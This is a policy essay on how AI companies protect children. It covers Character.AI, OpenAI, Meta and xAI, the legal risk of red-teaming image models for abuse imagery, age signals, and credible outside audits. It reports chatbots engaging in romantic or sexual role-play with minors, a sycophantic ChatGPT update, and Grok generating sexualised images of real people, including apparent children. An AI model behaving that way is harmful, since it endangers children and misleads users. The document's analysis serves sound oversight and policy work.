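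The number of abusive accounts that a company closes can't measure prevention, because it depends on both how many such accounts exist and what share of them the company finds. A company that finds 10% of 1,000 abusive accounts closes 100. If it halves the number of abusive accounts and doubles its detection rate, it still closes 100 (20% of 500), so the count doesn't show the improvement. If the number of abusive accounts doubles and the detection rate stays the same, the company closes 200, which looks like tougher enforcement even though the problem has grown.

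Even an accurate count doesn't measure how much abuse was prevented. A banned offender may open another account an hour later, or the ban may have stopped him from contacting a child. To estimate prevention, a company could regularly check random samples of material for abuse that its detectors missed. The Coalition has promised guidance on measuring prevalence and planned to finish it in 2026.

Google's search warnings come closer to showing prevention. The Tech Coalition helped fund University of Kent research into people who search for CSAM, and Google used the findings to revise the warnings and offers of help it shows these users. The Coalition credits the changes with "measurable reductions in harmful search behavior" but gives no figures. No scandal seems to have prompted the revision, although Google had introduced earlier warnings in 2013 after the British prime minister publicly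 demanded action.

### Character.AI's bar on under-18s

Character.AI let users as young as 13 talk to thousands of artificial characters. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a breakdown. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes the breakdown as closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the characters. His mother sued that October, and on the same day the company announced new protections, including a message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. In December, days after another lawsuit, it announced a separate model for teenagers.

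A year later, on October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by November 25. By the time of the announcement, more families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information, and two US senators had introduced a bill, the day before, to ban AI companions for minors. Although this outside pressure came first, the ban was a much stricter measure than a warning or a parental setting, because it took away the company's main product from a whole group of users.

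There is little public evidence of how well the ban worked. State attorneys general say the company holds data from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. This suggests that the company was turning away a sizeable part of its audience, but it doesn't show that children were still chatting, because the minors' accounts could be old and unused.

Character.AI settled several of the lawsuits in early 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on October 12. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The bankruptcy is weak evidence that strictness ruined the company, since the lawsuits concerned its conduct before the bar. On December 2 it chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed less than three weeks earlier, as the winning bidder for its app. The bid was worth more than $32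 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash and that the deal includes the user accounts.

The sale of Character.AI exposes a weakness of voluntary protections, because a new owner can drop them unless a law, contract or court order prevents it. Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, says the buyer is committed to the company's safety standards. Before the auction, 42 attorneys general had tried to block a sale because of the children's data, and states were still objecting ahead of a court hearing in December. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites Character.AI in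 arguing for legal duties instead of voluntary commitments.

### OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI knew about some of the risks before any family sued. It began studying users' emotional attachment in 2024, and in April 2025 it withdrew a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot too sycophantic. That month Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, and that same day the company published a plan that included parental controls. It released the controls on September 29, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch. They let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.

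On September 16, the day Adam's father testified at a Senate hearing, OpenAI also announced that it would estimate users' ages. The system, which OpenAI began to introduce widely in January 2026, uses clues such as the hours when an account is active to judge whether its owner is under 18. It applies stricter settings to suspected minors, so unlike parental controls, it can protect children whose parents do nothing. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age.

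OpenAI went further in August 2026 by introducing ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter filters for subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company tries to enrol young users automatically. Any automatic system will mistake some children for adults and some adults for children. A public estimate of how many children OpenAI's system mistakes for adults would help show how much protection it provides. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) argues that governments should require age checks, while ITIF counts age verification among the ineffective ideas that lawmakers have borrowed from social media regulation.

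There is some evidence that OpenAI's changes to its model worked. In October 2025 the company reported that clinicians had compared answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesirable ones from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. This was the company's own test, and it did not measure what happened to users afterwards. The evidence on parental alerts is less encouraging. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test with deliberately high-risk conversations in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often the alerts fail, but parents can't take the absence of an alert as proof that their child is safe.

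### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta is the clearest example of a company changing a rule because outsiders found it. In early 2024, some of its safety staff objected to romantic chatbots involving minors, according to internal emails that New Mexico's attorney general later filed in court. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to children. Yet Meta's written policy allowed romantic conversations with minors until Reuters asked about it shortly before publishing its story in August.

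At the end of August 2025, after senators and state attorneys general protested, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers, and not to have romantic conversations with them. In October it announced parental controls for its AI characters. In January 2026, shortly before a child-safety trial in New Mexico, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

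By August 2026 Meta had also agreed to sweeping changes in how minors can use Instagram and Facebook (Wilkins, 2026). These changes are hard to count as self-regulation, as the article's title, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*, suggests. Suspending teenagers' access to the AI characters was at least a strong safeguard, since it prevented the characters from flirting with them. But it worked only if Meta knew which users were teenagers, and it left the company's general assistant available to them.

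### xAI and the Grok images

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released an image generator with a "spicy" mode for sexual material in August 2025. In late December the social network X, which xAI owned, made it easy for users to have the company's chatbot, Grok, edit photographs that other people had posted. Users quickly began asking it to undress women and girls. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

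xAI already had a rule against sexualising children, but its safeguards did not reliably enforce it. At the start of January 2026 Grok's account acknowledged lapses, while regulators in several countries demanded explanations. On January 9 the company restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. This made abusers easier to identify but left the capability on sale. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. On January 14, the day California announced its own, X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

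These measures came after the harm and the pressure, and they were incomplete. In February, Reuters journalists found that Grok would still often sexualise photographs of them, even when told that the person pictured had not consented. The photographs were of adults, so the test does not show how well Grok protected children at the time. SpaceX took over xAI the same month and became responsible for any safeguards Grok has had since.

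X's record also shows that a company can cooperate against known abuse and still release an AI tool that makes new abuse images easy to create. The Tech Coalition lists X among the 12 companies that contributed regularly in 2024 to Lantern, which helps companies find offenders.

### Did pressure cause the changes?

In all four cases, the main safeguard followed both a known problem and pressure from outside.

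| Company | Problem known by | Outside pressure | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | October 2024 at the latest | Lawsuits from October 2024; federal inquiry in September 2025 | Bar on open-ended chat for under-18s, October–November 2025 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 for sycophancy; attachment under study from 2024 | Lawsuit in August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025; age prediction, January 2026 |
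| Meta | Early 2024, from staff objections | Press reports in April and August 2025 | Rule removed, August 2025; AI characters suspended for teenagers, January 2026 |
| xAI | Start of January 2026 at the latest | Public outcry and regulators' demands, January 2026 | Limits on image editing, January 2026 |

This sequence suggests that pressure caused the changes, but it can't prove it. A child's death can shock a company's staff as well as prompt a lawsuit, so the staff might have acted even if nobody had sued. New safeguards also take time to build. OpenAI released its parental controls 34 days after the Raine lawsuit, so some of the work may have begun before the suit, in which case the suit might have changed only the release date.

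The choice of companies also matters, because all four are well known in this debate for something that went wrong. A company that fixes a problem before it hurts anyone causes no scandal and is easy to overlook, so a list of scandals will make the whole industry look more reactive than it is.

The timing still makes outside pressure the most likely explanation for at least some of the changes. Meta had approved its policy and kept it until journalists asked about it, and it is hard to think of another reason for deleting the passage then. xAI tightened its rules in steps as more governments intervened. The evidence that pressure led OpenAI to act is weaker because the company had already been studying the underlying problem, though it is unlikely to be a coincidence that it published its plan on the day of the lawsuit.

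OpenAI also adopted protections apparently without a scandal of its own to prompt them. When it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it had already removed the most explicit sexual material from the training data and blocked adult images. It later built a classifier that estimates whether a picture shows someone under 18, and it restricts edits to pictures of minors, as Portnoff and Simpson record. Criminal law against CSAM gave OpenAI a strong reason to be careful, and few paying customers would leave over such a restriction, but xAI had the same reasons to act. OpenAI published figures on the classifier's performance in December 2024, a year before users began asking Grok to undress children.

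## Which child-safety problems can no single company solve?

Criminal law gives AI companies a strong reason to keep abuse imagery out of their models, but it also makes it risky to check whether they have succeeded. Even a company that put children ahead of profit would face this problem. It also couldn't be sure which users were children, control a model after others had downloaded it, or claim a public mandate to decide what is suitable for a 13-year-old.

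### Testing a model for CSAM can be a crime

Developers look for dangerous behaviour by "red teaming", which means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output. For most harms this carries little legal risk. A tester who gets a chatbot to encourage self-harm can show the transcript to the engineers. But a tester who gets an image model to produce CSAM may have committed a serious crime by making the image, and another by keeping it as evidence.

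Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that US federal law protects neither companies nor researchers who run such tests. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own possession law, but a state can't waive the federal one. Testers also can't be certain in advance whether a model's output will be illegal. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, explains in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material but not all of it, and that it doesn't protect faked pornographic images of teenage girls.

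Companies therefore use substitutes. The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) advises them to test lawful content and scenarios where they can't test illegal ones, and acknowledges that this limits what they can learn. Tests sometimes produce illegal images by accident. Companies must report these images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. The Coalition has written a reporting template that identifies the images as test results with no ordinary suspect to pursue.

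Even Thorn, which specialises in this field, would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky, its engineer David Rust-Smith told Mithani. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners that can legally store the material.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow law protecting testers. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute them, as it did in 2022 for good-faith security researchers whose work might break the federal hacking law. But a later administration could withdraw that promise. Pfefferkorn also says some people in Congress see any such protection as a favour to Big Tech.

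A more serious worry is that an offender could pose as a tester. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but also academics and nonprofits that want to test a model without the company's approval, so the company would still choose its own examiners. A company can promise not to sue these outsiders, as *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes, but it can't stop a prosecutor from charging them.

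In a New York Times article in January 2026, after the Grok scandal, Riana Pfefferkorn argued that current law "frightens companies" away from rigorous testing, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*. In the same article, she called for immediate congressional hearings on the subject, according to Stanford HAI's page *Riana Pfefferkorn*. Fear of the law can't fully explain xAI's failure, because Grok was undressing adults too, and xAI could have lawfully tested for that with photographs of consenting adults.

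In July 2026, the Tech Coalition was still asking policymakers for a clearer legal basis for testing. Congress has paid more attention to abuse images that already exist. In May 2026, the Senate passed a bill to protect cloud companies that store such images for the police, according to BillTrack50. Another bill, announced in Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), would encourage developers to remove known images from their training data. Neither bill addresses the new images that a test might create.

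Britain went further in November 2025, when its government announced that it would let authorised technology companies and child-safety charities test AI models for CSAM before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledges that companies were either legally blocked from such testing or faced "significant legal risk". Under the scheme, a minister can authorise organisations, attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission. A tester who breaks the conditions could face a criminal fine. The scheme also covers tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

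The legislation became law on April 29, 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but this did not by itself make testing legal. The Act lets ministers create the defence, but they still have to write regulations, get both Houses of Parliament to approve them, and authorise individual testers. Until then, a company that runs a test takes much the same risk as before.

Only a government can grant the missing permission, which would make a company's own testing possible, not replace it. In Britain, it could also let a charity run its own tests. But a company with permission may still choose not to test. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes one reaction to the announcement that called for a "mandatory duty" on developers to test.

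### Finding out which users are children

Many protections, such as the break reminders in California's SB 243, work only if the operator knows that a user is a minor. Children can give a false birthday, so a company may demand identity documents. Many teenagers have none, and collecting them leaves the company holding sensitive data. A company can also guess age from behaviour, as OpenAI does, but guesses are least reliable near the age limits, where they matter most. In 2025 analysts at the California Legislature called the lack of a standard, private way to identify children a "basic infrastructure gap".

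California's answer is AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A parent who sets up a phone or computer for a child enters the child's age or date of birth.
2. The operating system turns this into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
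3. When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket, and the operating system or app store sends it.
4. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range. The developer must rely on the bracket unless it has clear and convincing information of its own that the bracket is wrong.

The last step means an operator can't avoid its duties by claiming not to know that a user is 12. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

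Nobody has to verify the age that the parent enters. The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks and would gain from a stricter law, complained that the bill did not require "any degree of age assurance", according to Privacy Daily's *Age Verification Providers Criticize Calif. Bill on Age Assurance Signals* (2025). But asking a parent once is better than letting a nine-year-old type in a birthday for every new app. The signal should work best for younger children, whose parents usually set up their devices.

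The law's biggest gap is the web browser. A chatbot receives an age signal when a child opens its app, but not when the child visits its website. The browser is also an app and can receive the signal, but the law doesn't require it to pass the signal on to websites, and it forbids developers from sharing the signal with third parties for other purposes.

Legislators knew about this, and an early version of AB 1043 covered websites, but its author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, narrowed it because of technical and policy complications. In 2026 her follow-up bill, AB 1856, would have made browsers relay the signal to websites legally required to verify ages. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that online services have no uniform way of doing this, unlike apps, which reach users through app stores. The legislature had dropped the browser rules by July, according to the Electronic Frontier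 Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group that had opposed them. CyberInsider reports that both houses then passed the rest of the bill with no votes against it.

Critics also worry about privacy. EFF's *A.B. 1043's Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone* (2026) warns that people may have to give age information to more companies than ever, which increases the risk of leaks and misuse. EFF also expects the threat of fines to push operating system providers towards checking identity documents or scanning faces. This is plausible but far from certain, because the law excuses providers that make a good-faith effort but still send a wrong age signal.

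Shared devices are a harder problem because the signal describes the main user, so an app might treat a nine-year-old on a family tablet as an adult. A wrong signal could be worse than none, because developers must rely on it unless they have strong evidence that it is wrong. A system like OpenAI's age prediction might still catch some of these errors.

The main alternative, in which every service checks ages itself, seems worse for privacy than AB 1043, under which a chatbot company receives only an age bracket. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) notes that smaller AI companies may be tempted to make money from the data they collect, and that Character.AI's privacy policy already allowed it to share user data with advertising partners. A year later, Character.AI was selling its user accounts in a bankruptcy.

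The legislature sets the common rule here, and Apple, Google and other operating system makers supply the age signal. Together, the rule and the signal replace part of the company's work in estimating ages, but the company still has to build a product that is safe for the children the signal identifies.

### Offenders and models beyond a company's reach

A company can ban an offender only from its own service. Members of Lantern can warn one another about offenders, but companies can decline to join. A regulator can impose requirements on companies that would not act voluntarily. In November 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, finalised rules requiring all platforms that host users' content to permanently ban adults they find grooming children or sharing CSAM, with some exceptions. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the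 rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Companies would still have to find the offenders before the ban requirement could apply.

An offender may not need a company's service. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which means anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. People can run image models on ordinary home computers, as Pfefferkorn noted in 2024. The developer of a model run this way can't see what people make, add a filter or close their accounts. Ofcom can't do much either. When campaigners asked it to require phones to be scanned for abuse images, it replied that it had no power to regulate devices.

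Offenders also train these models further to make abuse imagery, and some sell the results, according to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The IWF found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

Developers can make this harder by cleaning their training data before they release a model. Outsiders can help, as the Stanford researchers did with LAION-5B, but removing known abuse images may not stop a model from making new ones. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model trained on filtered data. Her team had used automatic filtering to remove about 94% of the examples of a concept, such as images of children, but the model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses.

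A developer could also refuse to release its weights. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, favors models that stay on the provider's servers, because the provider can then learn of abuse, update its safeguards and withdraw the model if they fail. It also concludes that a provider can't rule out prosecution in Germany by forbidding CSAM in its terms of use or offering the model only in other countries. A company could therefore face legal risk in the United States for testing a model too directly and in Germany for releasing one with weak safeguards. Yet one developer's caution changes little if its competitors publish similar models, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

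No operator can control how those copies are used, so that task falls to the criminal law. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed or altered to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt models, not at mainstream developers. It did not come into force when the Act passed, and police will still have to find the people who hold the files.

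Nudify tools are easier to disrupt because their makers need customers. If they sell through an app store, Apple or Google can remove the app, and payment companies can refuse their business wherever they sell. The company whose image model a nudify tool uses may be unable to cut it off, especially if the model is open. But app stores earn commission on sales, so they have a financial reason not to remove these apps, and a removed tool can continue as a website.

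Children can move between services too. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), reports that when US states began to require age checks on pornography sites, some users disguised their location and others went to sites that ignored the law. Sites without age checks also gained many British visitors in the month after Britain began enforcing similar rules. CSMaP fears that limits on chatbots could push children towards foreign services or open models with even fewer safeguards. This risk is greater for a resourceful 16-year-old than for a nine-year-old. It is a reason to enforce the same minimum rules on small and foreign services as on famous ones.

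### Deciding what is suitable for a child

Suppose a company knew that a user was 14 and could control everything its chatbot wrote. It would still have to decide whether the chatbot may flirt with her, explain contraception or keep a secret from her parents. Some of this depends on facts that psychologists can study, such as whether nightly conversations with a chatbot make a lonely teenager lonelier, though many AI companies lack the clinical expertise to study them well. But research can't determine how much a girl's privacy should count against her parents' wish to know, and families disagree about it.

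Companies have set very different rules on sexual content. In 2025, CSMaP notes, OpenAI prohibited it for all users, Meta's policy allowed "sensual" conversations with minors, and Grok offered what some called a "porn companion". OpenAI soon changed its position. That September it promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and a month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would allow erotica for verified adults. The two policies are compatible if the age checks work, but parents had no vote on either.

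Private bodies already make judgments of this kind. Hollywood's trade association runs the American film-rating system, and many parents are happy to rely on it. But raters can watch a whole film before children see it, and they can't review a chatbot's replies in advance because it writes them during the conversation. CSMaP sees a similar problem with state pornography laws, most of which apply to sites where a substantial share of the content, typically a third or more, is pornographic. Nobody can calculate that share for a chatbot, because it has no fixed content.

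AB 1043 lets an app's developer learn that a user is between 13 and 15 but does not specify what the app may show her. EFF expects nervous developers to block minors from material that minors have a constitutional right to see. The film industry's association asked for a way for developers to have app stores block downloads by minors. The Assembly committee's analysis rejects the idea because any developer could then avoid its legal duties by shutting children out, and families could no longer decide whether their children use the app.

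Elected legislatures have the best claim to set a minimum standard. The CHATBOT Act, for example, would require family accounts, parental consent for teenagers and protective default settings. The bill passed the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously in August 2026 and awaits a vote of the full Senate, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which supports it. Under the bill, the law would set the defaults instead of companies, and parents would make some of the other decisions, such as how long a child may chat. Parental control is not always a good answer, since some teenagers need help because of their parents.

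ITIF expects that the First Amendment will often keep American legislatures from deciding child-safety questions. When it does, clinicians and nonprofits such as the Youth AI Safety Institute can help companies decide well, but these experts have no more public authority than the companies do.

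## What makes an outside check credible?

Outside experts can check a company's claims about child safety even without authority to make rules. But a checker can be careless or too close to the company, and its report may look the same as an honest one. The best evidence on what keeps checkers honest comes from factories in western India, where researchers could compare auditors' reports with the air and water pollution the factories actually released.

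### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed relevant degrees, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports, but the plant still chose and paid them.

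Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants and made four changes there:

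1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

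The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also visited a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could see how honest the ordinary audits were.

Many of the ordinary audits were dishonest. Auditors reported that 93% of the ordinary plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% of those plants exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the ordinary audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut this to roughly 5%.

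Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had changed the rules. The reform therefore changed auditors' financial incentives rather than just replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary), and nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

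The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced all the changes together. The bonuses may have helped, since reported pollution at these plants jumped when the bonuses began. The results might also fade over a longer period, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

Auditing a chatbot is very different from auditing a textile plant. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, while two testers can have very different conversations with the same chatbot. This difference probably makes the findings more worrying for AI. If auditors will falsify a number that somebody else can measure a week later, they should find it even easier to slant a judgment about whether a chatbot was manipulative.

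### Paid checkers under US children's privacy law

For more than two decades, the United States has relied on private groups to check how companies handle children's privacy. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. An industry group can ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to approve a "safe harbor" programme with its own rules and inspections. A company that follows an approved programme's rules counts as complying with COPPA.

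The conditions for approval are sensible. When the FTC voted 4-0 to approve a programme from a company called Aristotle, it explained that a programme must protect children at least as well as the federal rule does, assess its members independently and give them effective incentives to comply. But members pay for the programme and can choose which one to join, so a strict programme risks losing business to an easier one. The plants in Gujarat had the same kind of choice.

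TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites and also ran a safe harbor programme, promised to recertify its customers every year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It had also let customers keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle and agreed to report more about its work on COPPA. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said the missed checks were less than 10% of the total. But a parent looking at a seal couldn't tell whether TRUSTe had recertified that website on time.

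New York's attorney general later found faults in TRUSTe's children's programme. TRUSTe scanned its customers' websites each year for tracking software, but the scans often left out the children's pages. It also accepted customers' assurances that their trackers complied with COPPA instead of checking, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The attorney general further alleged that TRUSTe had certified children's sites despite having information that third parties were collecting data there in ways COPPA prohibits, according to Hunton, another law firm. TRUSTe paid $100,000 and promised to tighten its assessments.

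MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program* notes that Aristotle, which policed children's websites, is mainly known for supplying data to political campaigns. In 2021 the FTC warned that Aristotle might not be monitoring its members sufficiently. Aristotle's reply was inadequate, and the agency's staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on June 1, and the FTC formally removed it from its list of approved programs that August. Samuel Levine, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, said that self-regulatory bodies have a "clear conflict of interest" when the companies they police also fund them.

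It was the first removal in the two decades since the COPPA rule took effect. TRUSTe had missed checks for about seven years, so lax oversight by the FTC is at least as likely an explanation as the other programmes doing their job.

The FTC's amended *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (Federal Register, 2025) now requires every programme to publish a list of its members and the services it has certified, and to update the list every six months. Programmes must also send the FTC a yearly report with copies of complaints, a summary of their assessments, any disciplinary action and a description of their business model, including whether they sell members other services such as training. The report must name companies that have left the programme, which could help the FTC notice if a company moves from a strict programme to an easier one.

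The conflict of interest remains under the amendments because companies can still choose and pay their checker. A parent can now find out that a programme has certified an app, but not what the programme's assessors found. The programme has to give the FTC individual results only if the agency asks for them. The rule also doesn't require anyone to repeat a random sample of the assessments, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

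### Why the Internet Watch Foundation is different

If industry funding alone were enough to discredit an outside checker, it would discredit the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) too. Internet companies set up the IWF in 1996 to take reports of illegal material and tell hosts what to remove, according to its *Who we are*. The industry still provides most of its money. The Charity Commission's *Financial history INTERNET WATCH FOUNDATION* lists income of £7.05 million in the year to March 2025, only about £526,000 of it from government grants. The IWF's more than 200 members pay fees in bands ranging from £1,000 to "£80,000+", according to its *Trustees’ Report & Financial Statements* (2024).

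The IWF's members include AI companies whose products could generate the imagery it works to remove, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, and the image-model developers Stability AI and Black Forest Labs.

These companies are paying for something very different from what TRUSTe's customers bought. A company in a safe harbor programme is buying a certificate, and it may prefer a checker that asks fewer questions. An IWF member gets tools, including a list of hashes for blocking known abuse images, as the IWF (2024) explained when Stability AI joined. The list would be less useful to the member if it missed illegal images or included lawful ones, so the fee gives the IWF a reason to be accurate. But membership is not a safety certificate, and a parent can't tell from Anthropic's or OpenAI's fee how well the company's own safeguards work.

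The IWF also judges images against British criminal law, which its members can't alter. Its analysts hold a grading qualification from the National Crime Agency. An agreement between prosecutors and police chiefs recognises the IWF's role in handling abuse imagery, and prosecutors can refer to its reports in court. Once the IWF has notified a British host of illegal material, the host has a legal duty to quickly remove the material or block access to it.

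By the IWF's account, three of the 11 places on its board are for trustees from the industry. The chair and the other seven trustees are independent, and the IWF advertises nationally for most of them. A separate council of members advises the board but has no control over how the charity is run. The IWF offers board minutes to its members on request, which seems backwards for a body that needs to show the public it is independent of them.

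Quality officers review samples of the analysts' work every day, and a retired High Court judge leads an outside inspection every two years, according to the IWF's *Audits and inspections*. But the inspection after the 2019 one did not take place until November 2022. The judge, Sir Mark Hedley, brought a psychologist, a police specialist and a director from a cybersecurity company, and the team spent two days at the IWF, according to Hedley, Gibbons and colleagues. The IWF's board requested the inspection and could presumably have chosen not to, though it did publish the report.

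Some critics of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) have worried less about leniency than about a private body with close industry ties censoring the internet without approval from the police, a court or the government. Lord Macdonald, a former director of public prosecutions, examined this concern in a 2014 audit. He found that the charity's main work was consistent with human rights law, but that courts could review its decisions because it performs a public function. The board accepted his proposal that a retired judge have the final say on appeals, according to the IWF's *Human Rights Audit*. It postponed a decision on his proposal that the IWF deal only with child abuse material.

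In 2025, IWF analysts assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 contained or led to abuse material, according to the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*. They left nearly a third unconfirmed, which shows that they don't accept every report. These figures can't show that the analysts judged the reports correctly, and the legal standard and the inspections are better evidence of that.

All this makes the IWF a credible judge of whether an image is illegal. It is harder to tell whether the IWF is independent when it decides which companies to criticise or which laws to support. Its chair writes in the IWF's *Trustees' Annual Report & Accounts* that she expects to increase membership, and an inspection of the hotline wouldn't reveal whether the charity had been lenient with a member. The IWF also has an interest in making the problem look large, because alarm can attract members and donors.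 Its chief executive has called for the government to step in on product safety, which is some evidence that members' fees have not stopped the charity from speaking out. The conflict of interest would be worse for a group that rated its own funders' products, because each funder would have a direct stake in the score.

### Seven conditions

These cases, together with the chemical industry's experience of auditing itself, suggest seven conditions for a credible check.

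| Condition | What it requires | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Independence in selection and payment | The company doesn't choose the checker or control its pay | Plants in Gujarat could hire auditors who would report what they wanted |
| Access | The checker can see whatever bears on the question | TRUSTe's scans often missed the children's pages |
| Competence | The checker has the skills to recognise a problem | IWF analysts need training to tell illegal images from legal ones |
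| An external standard | The criteria come from outside the company | Auditors in the chemical industry confirmed that companies had management systems, not that they polluted less |
| Publication | Findings reach the public, or at least a regulator, without the company's permission | TRUSTe's customers could display a seal after it had missed their yearly check |
| Consequences | A bad finding costs the company something | In Gujarat, it was the plants facing severe penalties that cleaned up |
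| Oversight of the checker | Somebody else tests the checker's work | Auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when engineers repeated some of their readings |

Meeting most of the conditions may not be enough. The old system in Gujarat had auditors with the right degrees, who could enter the plants and measure pollution against a legal limit. The regulator was willing to punish offenders, and in the year before the experiment about a tenth of the plants had their utilities disconnected at least once. But the regulator had so little faith in the audits that it hardly used them.

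An auditor who has worked with a company for years knows where to look, while a new one may need months to understand how an AI company trains and tests its models. Randomly assigning auditors every year would make them more independent, but it would waste much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it takes time to learn a client's business. The company still couldn't dismiss an auditor for writing an unfavorable report, which is the important part of the reform.

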